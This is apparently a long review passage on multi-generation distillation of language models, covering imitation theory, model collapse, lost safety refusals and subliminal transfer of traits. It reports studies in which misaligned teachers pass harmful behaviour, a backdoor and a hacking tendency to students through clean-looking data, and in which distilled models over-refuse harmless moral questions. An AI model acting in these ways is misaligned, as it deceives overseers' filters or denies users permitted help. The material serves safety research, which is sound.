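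### When plain imitation is enough

Asking an expert to label every attempt is expensive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can often avoid the quadratic growth without it. They studied students that minimise the same loss as SFT. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the student is capable of copying it exactly. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward that the student loses relative to the expert is at most

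$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward for one run of the task, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (ways of behaving) the student chooses from. The length $T$ does not appear, so if $R$ is fixed, a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. But if every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and the loss grows in proportion.

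This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They took the error rate per step as given and calculated how much harm it could do, while Foster and colleagues calculated how rare errors become when a student trains on whole runs. A policy that often deviates from the expert somewhere in a run gives the expert's runs a low probability, so it has a high loss. Training therefore limits the chance of any deviation during a run, however many steps the run has. That chance is the same whether the student or the expert is in control, since both follow the same path until they first disagree.

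The error bound can still depend on the length of the task through $|\Pi|$, the size of the student's policy class, when the student has separate parameters for every step. Language models, however, use the same weights for every token. Foster and colleagues proved that with shared weights, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on plain imitation for every problem. They still expect interaction to help with particular problems.

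Assistants don't fully meet the conditions, however. A language model draws its answers at random, so it can act differently in the same situation. When the expert is random in this way and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, even for interactive methods. Growth is linear again if no single action changes the final outcome much. A small student may also be unable to copy a large teacher exactly, and the resulting penalty can grow with the task's length.

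In Foster and colleagues' experiments, task length made no significant difference to how well students controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game. But students that had to close nested brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, which needed a more complex network. A long conversation with many earlier statements to keep track of may be more like the bracket task than the walking task.

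*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) gives practical evidence for plain imitation. When one student had to learn several teachers' skills, carefully tuned off-policy training worked about as well as on-policy training.

### Correcting the student's own text

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student has just written, is the language-model version of DAgger. DAgger's expert names one correct action, whereas the teacher rates every possible token. The student also usually writes new text throughout training instead of building up one large dataset, as DAgger does.

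Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, with students of 77 million to 800 million weights and a teacher of about 3 billion. The students improved 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All of them had first gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because a student has to write reasonable text before the teacher's corrections are useful.

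Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches. It compares on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. The post also cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who used on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning to improve the same student on competition mathematics. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours, and reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920.

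The same post gives an example of what such grading can miss. A question asked how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and gave a number, although the cubes would have melted. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that started the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Something similar could happen with behaviour. After three paragraphs of flattery, even a candid teacher might predict a fourth, so the useful correction would have to come at the start.

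The teacher can also face unfamiliar text. *ADWIN* (2026) reports that as a student's answer gets longer, it moves into text the teacher would rarely produce, and the teacher's probabilities spread over more options. One response is to train only on the beginnings of answers. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that 10% of the usual length could be enough to match full training on reasoning tasks, and that shortening the answers cut training time by up to 82%. Training only on beginnings would not help with an assistant that behaves well at first and goes wrong late in a conversation.

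The opposite gap occurs in situations that the teacher reaches and the student does not. For example, if a teacher asks a worried user a careful question and the student never does, the student gets no practice in handling the reply. *CoRD* (2026) found that in text from such situations, students started 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher than in their own text, and that on-policy distillation left most of this gap in place. *CoRD* therefore trains on text from a blend of the two models that leans towards the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues' method also allows a mixture of the student's text and a fixed set of examples.

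### Where the teacher's guidance helps and where it misleads

In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) examined individual tokens to find out which corrections are useful. At points where an answer could continue in several ways, they had the student finish it many times from each option and counted how often it was right. They used these counts to work out an ideal direction for changing the student's probabilities. They then compared that direction with the one distillation would push in, on a scale from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the opposite).

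The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Three of the eight teachers were larger Qwen3 models, and the other five were the student itself with worked solutions in its prompt. The questions came from BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

On BoolQ, the average score was just under 0.03, with a standard deviation of more than 0.8. At a single token, then, the teacher often pushed strongly in the right direction or strongly in the wrong one. Some disagreements were only about style, such as "four" or "4". The guidance was better when the student was on its way to a wrong answer:

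| Student and test | Score when the answer ended up right | Score when it ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, BoolQ | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7B, BoolQ | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6B, MMLU | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7B, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The last difference is not statistically significant on its own, but it becomes significant when tokens are weighted by how much they matter for success. The scores also rose slightly towards the end of an answer. This fits poorly with the drift that *ADWIN* describes, although the two studies measured different things and BoolQ answers are short.

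No teacher was best in every case. The smaller student got better guidance from itself, prompted with a correct solution, than from any larger model. For the larger student on BoolQ, the 8-billion-parameter teacher was narrowly the best. Adding a wrong solution beside the correct one usually made the guidance worse, but it gave the best result on the two harder of four competition mathematics problems. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that guidance helps only if the student can follow it, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

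Their derivation also explains why on-policy training is slow to teach new behaviour. The change to a token's score is proportional to the probability the student already gives that token, so the score of a token the student almost never chooses hardly changes, even if the teacher strongly prefers it.

All of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. Nobody can count in the same way how often a sentence leads to a kind or honest conversation. If the pattern carries over to conversational behavior, on-policy distillation would be most useful when a student misbehaves. A chain that kept training an already well-behaved student would mostly add weak and noisy corrections.

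### From one generation to the next

DAgger and on-policy distillation both treat the teacher as correct. In a chain, the teacher is the previous generation, which may already have drifted. Even a student that made no copying errors in any conversation would inherit all of the teacher's faults.

A simple model separates inherited errors from new ones. Let $d_n$ be generation $n$'s distance from the intended behaviour, for instance the share of its answers that contain a certain fault. Then

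$$d_{n+1}=L\,d_n+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fresh error in each round and $L$ is the share of the old error passed on. Starting from $d_0=0$, the distance after $n$ rounds is

$$d_n=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-L^n}{1-L}\quad(L\neq1),\qquad d_n=n\varepsilon\quad(L=1).$$

The table shows the result when each round adds a fresh error of 0.01. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements from any chain of assistants.

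| $L$ | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.02 | levels off at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.07 | levels off at 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.10 | grows by 0.01 per round |
| 1.2 | 0.036 | 0.26 | grows faster and faster |

After three rounds, the last three rows are hard to tell apart, so a short trial may not reveal which kind of chain a developer has. With $L=1.2$, the model gives a distance of 1.87 after 20 rounds, but a share of answers can't exceed 1, so the growth would have to slow before then.

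Better distillation lowers $\varepsilon$ because the student makes fewer copying mistakes. It does not necessarily lower $L$, and a more faithful copy may bring $L$ closer to 1. In self-play, errors within a conversation also feed into errors across generations, because a mistake in a synthetic dialogue becomes training data and contributes to the next generation's fresh error.

An outside reference in each round can push $L$ below 1. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analysed diffusion models, a type commonly used to generate images. Each generation trained on a mixture of fresh real data, in proportion $\alpha$, and the previous model's output. When the error in each round was small, the contribution of an error from $m$ rounds earlier shrank by a factor of

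$$(1-\alpha)^{2m}.$$

With 10% fresh data, an error's contribution falls to 81% of its original size after one round and about 12% after ten. With 50% fresh data, it falls to 25% after one round. In a 20-generation experiment with artificial data, the output became steadily more scattered with 10% fresh data, spread moderately with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

Khelifa and colleagues used a squared measure of distance, so these factors do not translate directly into shares of faulty answers. Their fresh data also came from the true source, but an assistant's good behaviour has no such source. The nearest equivalent is answers newly written or checked by people or by a model outside the chain. A constitution in the teacher's prompt is a weaker reference, because the model interpreting it may have drifted.

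Selection that favours an error can push $L$ above 1. Suppose a teacher writes two answers to every prompt and a judge model keeps one. A small share $p$ of the teacher's answers are flattering, and when only one of the two is, the judge picks it with probability $q$. The flattering share of the training data is then

$$p^2+2p(1-p)q\approx 2qp.$$

If the student reproduces that share, $L$ is about $2q$. That gives $L=1.2$ for a judge that picks the flattering answer 60% of the time and $L=0.5$ for one that picks it 25% of the time. A preference as slight as 60% would be hard to notice in a handful of comparisons.

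$L$ may therefore differ from trait to trait. The same judge could reward flattery and penalize rudeness, so one chain would become more flattering and less rude, and an average over both traits might hardly change. $L$ also need not stay constant. A rare behaviour can vanish by chance if the sampled data contains none of it.

In these terms, Christiano's "basin of attraction" is the claim that $L$ is below 1 for corrigibility. Luca Rade's objection concerns errors that no overseer can recognise. An overseer's corrections cannot bring $L$ below 1 for such errors, but $L$ would rise above 1 only if something in the training or selection favoured them.

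## Good behaviour that is lost in copying

A student model can fail to learn its teacher's good behaviour because the training data contains too few examples of it. Even with plenty of examples, the student may copy the wording of careful answers without becoming reliably careful. Training can also weaken safe habits the student already had.

### When the sample contains no example

Suppose a teacher gives a certain careful response in a share $p$ of its answers, and a developer samples $N$ answers as training data. The probability that the data contains no example of the response is

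$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a particular response appears on average once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no examples, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. For a response that appears with probability $p$, a developer needs about $3/p$ answers to have a 95% chance of getting at least one example. The 12,000 texts that each student wrote in Open Character Training would almost certainly include something that happens in one text in 1,000, but would have about a 30% chance of missing something that happens in one in 10,000.

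Some behaviour is rare only because the situation is rare. Few users mention chest pain, so few answers advise calling an ambulance, and the developer can fix this by writing more such prompts. That works less well if the situation is common but the teacher responds well only once in 1,000 times. It then helps to train the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. The student can learn that a careful opening had a probability of 0.001 even when the sampled answer began differently. But it gets no training on the rest of the careful answer unless that opening appears somewhere in the data.

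Sampling settings can make a rare response rarer. At a temperature of $\tau$, the software raises every token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a careful answer depends on one token with a probability of one in 1,000, a temperature of 0.8 cuts this to about one in 5,600. If the next student copies that rate and the developer samples from it in the same way, the rate falls to about one in 49,000. Nucleus sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. If the usual alternative has a probability of 99.9%, this setting removes the careful option in the first round of sampling.

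### Copying the copies

Repeated copying eventually removes most rare behaviours, even if sampling is unbiased. If each student shows a behaviour in exactly the same share of answers as its training data, and then writes $N$ answers for the next student, that share will still change at random, because some samples will contain a few more examples than expected and others a few fewer. It stops changing when it reaches zero, after which no later student can learn the behaviour, or 100%, after which later students see nothing else.

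Given enough rounds, the behaviour either takes over or disappears. Chance errors do not change its average frequency across many chains, so a behaviour that starts at frequency $p$ takes over with probability $p$ and disappears with probability $1-p$. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the general result that a model trained only on its own output ends up with a single outcome, which is outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, its starting frequency. A response that starts at one in 1,000 therefore disappears 99.9% of the time and takes over 0.1% of the time. The rare takeover is more worrying when the response is a bad habit.

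Complete takeover can require thousands of rounds, but rare behaviour often disappears much sooner. The table shows the probability that a response has disappeared if it started at a frequency of one in 1,000.

| Answers sampled in each round | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

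Language models do not copy frequencies this exactly. A student may give a careful response that never appeared in its data, because it learned something similar from other examples or from its original training. It may also fail to learn a response that appeared only once. The calculation is therefore useful as a guide to how much data a chain needs, but it cannot predict how a particular assistant will behave.

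### Model collapse, and what the term means

The best-known work on this subject is a 2024 *Nature* article by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues about models that train on the output of earlier models. They called the result model collapse. Unlikely kinds of output disappear, and the rest becomes steadily less varied. Sampling error is one cause. The others, Xie and Hu explain, are that a model may be unable to represent its data exactly and that the training procedure is imperfect.

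Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that a chain can avoid collapse if the developer keeps the original data and adds each new batch to it. The copying calculation shows why this helps. If every student trains on all the batches so far, batch number $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the data, and its sampling error moves the overall share only $1/k$ as far. The variance of the share, a measure of how far it wanders, then stays below

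$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)\approx 1.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

however long the chain is. If each batch replaces the one before, the variance is already almost ten times $p(1-p)/N$ after ten rounds, and it keeps growing.

When each new batch is added to the earlier ones, a behaviour that appears in the first batch stays in the data, although its share may fall. Keeping the first batch doesn't help with behaviours it missed, and it also preserves any faults it had.

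Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extended the theory from a single chain to groups of models that learn from one another. They studied linear regression and a wider class of statistical estimators, not language models. A model's error stays under control if every model that feeds it can be traced back to a stable source, such as natural data or a frozen model originally trained on such data. In one example, a model learns both from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output, and Wu and colleagues class both models as collapsing. By this reasoning, a developer who mixes good original data with text from a closed self-training loop may still import the loop's errors.

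Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, identified eight definitions. Wu and colleagues say a model has collapsed only if its error is much larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data. Other definitions are based on the loss of unlikely outputs. An assistant that stops giving a response it used to give once in 1,000 times may therefore have collapsed by one definition but not by another.

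Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable without real data and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. This is true of the simple copying model while the chain trains only on its own output, but a developer who still has examples of the lost behaviour can put them back into the data.

### Ten generations of ordinary text

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tracked what disappears, and in what order, over ten generations. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and started every generation from each model's original weights. The first generation trained on 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. Each trained model then wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, which became the next generation's training data. Guo and colleagues ran each version five times.

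Researchers tracked 50 kinds of English sentence construction by their entropy, a measure of variety. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic grammatical patterns lasted 8.7. Rare irregular verbs changed too. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" survived in most places until the tenth.

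Chance explains little of this. A construction that occurs in one passage in 1,000 would appear about 50 times in each batch, and in the simple copying model, its chance of disappearing within ten rounds would be about 0.02%. The experiment used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling at 95%, both of which favour likely tokens. Raising the temperature to 1.0 preserved more variety, and lowering it to 0.5 preserved less. Guo and colleagues also attribute the loss to the model's tendency towards simple and regular forms.

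One measure, COGS, tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words. Accuracy on it rose from 34% to 39% by the third generation, then fell to 21% by the tenth. A developer who stopped testing after three generations would have concluded that the chain was helping.

Filtering made a large difference, but only when it selected for something useful. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score the passages on question answering, consistency and summarising, and kept the best 70%. After ten generations, COGS accuracy was 41% with this filter and 23% when a random 70% was kept, which was about the same as with no filter. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15% with the scoring filter, compared with 43% without it. A similar filter might protect an assistant's careful answers if the judge model recognises them and scores them highly.

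Without filtering, the runs approached much the same end state, even when the first batch was artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The changes had slowed but not stopped by the tenth generation. The paper estimates that 95% of the change would occur before generation 17 and, separately, that the runs would reach the end state at generation 25 to 30. Guo and colleagues interpret this end state as the original model's built-in expectations about language. Their experiment does not test whether behaviour works the same way, but if it does, a restarted chain would move towards the original model's habits and gradually lose what the first teacher added.

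Guo and colleagues' results on word frequencies are harder to interpret. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank raised to an exponent near 1. The exponent dropped from 1.07 to 0.82, which they count as a loss of variety, but on its own a smaller exponent means that common words dominate less.

### Five rounds of biographies

A chain can also get worse at handling less typical cases while its general ability holds up. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then went through five rounds of writing new biographies and training on them. In some runs it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in others it wrote a complete one after seeing three real examples.

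In the test, the model had to choose between a person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. Proskurina and colleagues compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences into one gap, in percentage points. After the initial training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was 42.1%.

| Training data and weights | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
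|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued biographies, restarted training | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Complete biographies, restarted training | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Continued biographies, continued training | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Complete biographies, continued training | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Repeated training lowered MMLU accuracy even in the control, which used human biographies instead of synthetic text. It does not explain the larger gender gap in three of the four synthetic runs. In the fourth, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank as the model became less accurate at identifying professions overall.

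Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ability declines. Their best evidence comes from restarted training on continued biographies, where the gap reached 17.5 points after one round while MMLU accuracy stayed at 42.2%. They also note that the models became better at predicting text, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's own training data, which may have become more predictable.

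In continued training on continued biographies, the model was at first 9 points less likely to recognise a male nurse than a female one, and 43 points less likely after five rounds. The trend was less clear for some professions. For people who worked as models, the difference switched from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men in a single round.

The two experiments show that repeated copying can damage less common cases while a general score stays the same or improves. They measure language and bias, not an assistant's values, so they don't show that honesty or concern for users fades at the same rate as rhetorical questions, or at all.

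### Refusals lost while training on harmless text

A single round of distillation can make an assistant less safe even when all the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small assistants that already refused most harmful requests on most of the tests. Each learned from about 15,000 ordinary instructions and a larger teacher from the same family. Half of the loss came from reference answers and half from the forward KL divergence between teacher and student.

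The study compared two ways of formatting the data. A chat template adds markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, while plain formatting omits these markers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety tests. All the models used the chat template during these tests.

| Student | Safety test | Before | After, plain format | After, chat template |
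|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| LLaMA, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

These students lost refusals they already had. The data gave them few or no refusals to copy, so this differs from failing to copy a teacher's refusals. The teacher was not always the cause. With the chat template, SFT on the reference answers alone raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to 53.2% and Qwen's HarmBench figure to 31.9%, slightly more than distillation did. For LLaMA on HarmBench, distillation did more harm than SFT.

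Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but their comparison suggests that whether the teacher and student use the same template matters more. LLaMA's HarmBench figure was between 11% and 14% when only one of them used the chat template. It rose to 30% when both used plain text and to 40% when both used the chat template.

The team also calculated each student's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. They compared this direction before and after distillation on a scale where 1 means no change. Students trained with the chat template scored between 0.53 and 0.75, and those trained on plain text scored at least 0.97. Yet LLaMA's HarmBench figure more than doubled after plain-text training, so an almost unchanged refusal direction does not guarantee that a model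 will refuse.

Plain formatting is only a partial remedy. It produced smaller gains in following instructions, and it protected the students less when the safety test also used plain text. In that test, Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure rose from 20% to 41%, and Qwen's from 45% to 58%. Some of the damage apparently didn't show up in the standard test because its format differed from that of the training. All of this damage came from a single round, and many rounds of training on a model's own harmless answers could weaken refusals further.

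### Better privacy, worse judgement

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested publicly released models that had learned to reason step by step, including one group that learned by distillation from a stronger teacher. They compared these models with ordinary assistants of the same family and size, and found that behaviour was better in some cases and worse in others.

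| Test | Ordinary assistant | Distilled reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data disclosed after examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Personal data disclosed after examples of refusal | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Stereotyped answers with a neutral instruction | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Correct answers to simple moral questions | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to answer those moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |

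Toxicity with a neutral instruction rose only slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%. A developer who checked only privacy and toxicity might therefore decide that the distillation was safe. A higher refusal rate also does not necessarily mean that a model is more careful. The distilled models seem to have become cautious about the wrong questions. They refused many harmless moral questions but declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25% for the ordinary assistants.

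Kini and colleagues found larger losses in another group of models, trained by SFT on written-out reasoning. The group's toxicity reached 41.9%, and it refused 82.7% of the moral questions. Such reasoning often comes from another model, so this training can also be distillation as defined here.

These comparisons do not prove that distillation removed good behaviour from the students. At least one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did not start from the assistant used as its baseline. According to DeepSeek, it started from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Some of its shortcomings may be due to a lack of safety training before distillation.

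### Learning to reason about safety and still giving unsafe answers

Deliberative alignment is a more direct attempt to pass on the reasons for good behaviour. A teacher receives a request and a relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A filter removes unsafe answers, and the student trains on the remaining answers and their reasoning without seeing the policy.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on the reasoning of seven teachers. Larger teachers were safer, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers could also weaken a student's general ability. A student with 14 billion weights lost about half of its score on tests of that ability after training on the reasoning of a teacher with 1.5 billion.

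All the students learned to reason about safety, but they still gave unsafe answers to some requests designed to get past their safeguards. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on the first attempt received a safe one more than half of the time, so the students had learned the safe response but did not give it consistently.

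To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the model it had been before distillation. The two versions' token probabilities and internal representations were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the original model. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. The two versions may differ more on safe answers simply because those answers contain more of the newly learned reasoning.

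If the researchers are right, restarted training has to correct the original model's unsafe habits again in every generation. Continued training would keep earlier corrections, but it would also keep any loss of refusals like the one Budathoki and colleagues found.

Pathmanathan and Huang used their finding to choose safer answers. They sampled eight answers to each request and picked the one whose internal representation was least similar to the original model's. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced successful attacks on three tests by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. It also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on MMLU. The method does not change the student's weights, so it would protect the next generation only if that generation were trained on the selected answers.

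## Unwanted traits that pass to the student through clean-looking data

A student model sometimes acquires an unwanted trait from its teacher even when the developer deletes every answer that shows the trait before training the student. In some experiments, the remaining text had no visible connection to the trait.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. A student learns subliminally if it acquires a trait from data that its teacher wrote about something unrelated. The team turned an ordinary assistant into a teacher by giving it a system prompt about its love of owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and a filter discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. The team then trained the original assistant, without the owl prompt, on the remaining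 lists and asked it in many ways about its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained like this named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

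The procedure closely resembles context distillation, but the result is more surprising because few people would expect a list of numbers to convey a love of owls. A developer who distils a constitution, by contrast, expects its content to show in the teacher's answers.

Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, a model that gave harmful answers to many kinds of question after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Students trained on these solutions gave harmful answers to open questions, while control students trained on the reasoning of aligned teachers did not. The controls matter because training on harmless text can itself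 weaken refusals, as Budathoki and colleagues found.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed faint references to the trait. They read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably detected the trait. Tests with a different student model give stronger evidence against such references. Lists written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not of a student based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a general hint about owls, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to learn from it too.

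GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits its claim to models with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. Cloud concludes in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that developers need to worry about the effect in only a few settings. But a chain of distillations is often one of those settings, because teacher and student share their starting weights in both self-distillation and restarted training.

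### Why a small step leads towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple case. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the training data is about.

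This can happen in a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its tendency to name owls is $b$. The developer makes an owl-loving teacher by raising $b$ by 0.1, which also raises the teacher's output on number prompts by 0.1. The student trains only on number prompts. Raising either weight reduces its error equally, so gradient descent raises both by 0.05, which gives the student half of the teacher's extra tendency to name owls.

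In a real network, let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the teacher's change and $\varepsilon$ its size. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

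$$\delta\theta\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,$$

and the part of this change that lies along the teacher's direction is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta\theta\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects its outputs for these prompts. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the change in the squared distance between the two models as $\|\delta\theta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\Delta^{\top}\delta\theta$. If the step points towards the teacher and is small enough, the second term is larger and the distance shrinks.

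The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights because it uses the same matrix $J$ twice, once for the effect of the teacher's change on its outputs and once for the student's response. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix is different and the product is no longer a square. Training on the numbers might then make the student like owls more, less, or about the same.

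Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first. A teacher that has changed more gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may end up recovering a smaller share of that change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits even though it trained only on meaningless extra outputs, never on the ones that stand for digits. The pull towards the teacher stayed weak but positive throughout training. A proposed remedy called liminal training reduced this pull but did not stop the student from acquiring the trait.

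The theorem implies that each student in a restarted chain starts where it can most easily pick up the teacher's trait. A student in a continued chain already has the trait.

### Paraphrases and neighbouring traits

Developers rarely train assistants on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences whose meaning the teacher could not choose. They gave a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano a prompt saying that it loved an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and another filter removed words related to the animal. They then trained the student, also GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

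The students named dolphins 19 percentage points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increases for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points. The increase for owls was not statistically significant, although the number lists had produced a strong owl effect.

In a second test, the sentences attacked the animal the teacher was supposed to love, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The effect hardly changed, at 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles. A second judge model flagged at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases as softening or reversing the criticism.

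Contradicting a trait in the training data might still block it. Gisler and colleagues also trained students on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same attacks, and these students did not name the animals significantly less often than the original model did. The hostile sentences apparently did little to change a preference in either direction. Text in which the assistant expresses its own dislike of dolphins might have worked better.

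A trait can also change on the way. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with a favourite colour, animal or city, and then measured every candidate answer instead of just the teacher's favourite. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a candidate answer $z'$, they calculated the average over questions $q$ of

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}.$$

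A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and training set-up, some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait. In 56.4%, a closely related answer did.

The teacher's trait gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance, since each set-up had 30 candidate answers. The signal therefore carries specific information about the teacher's trait, but imprecisely, so a developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact fault could miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong did not test whether behavioural faults also pass on imprecisely, for instance whether a teacher that flatters could produce a student that gives in too easily.

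Behaviour more complex than a preference for a particular animal can also pass to a student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of improved letter counting, a backdoor (behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in a simulated environment. These effects were sensitive to the exact set-up, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens.

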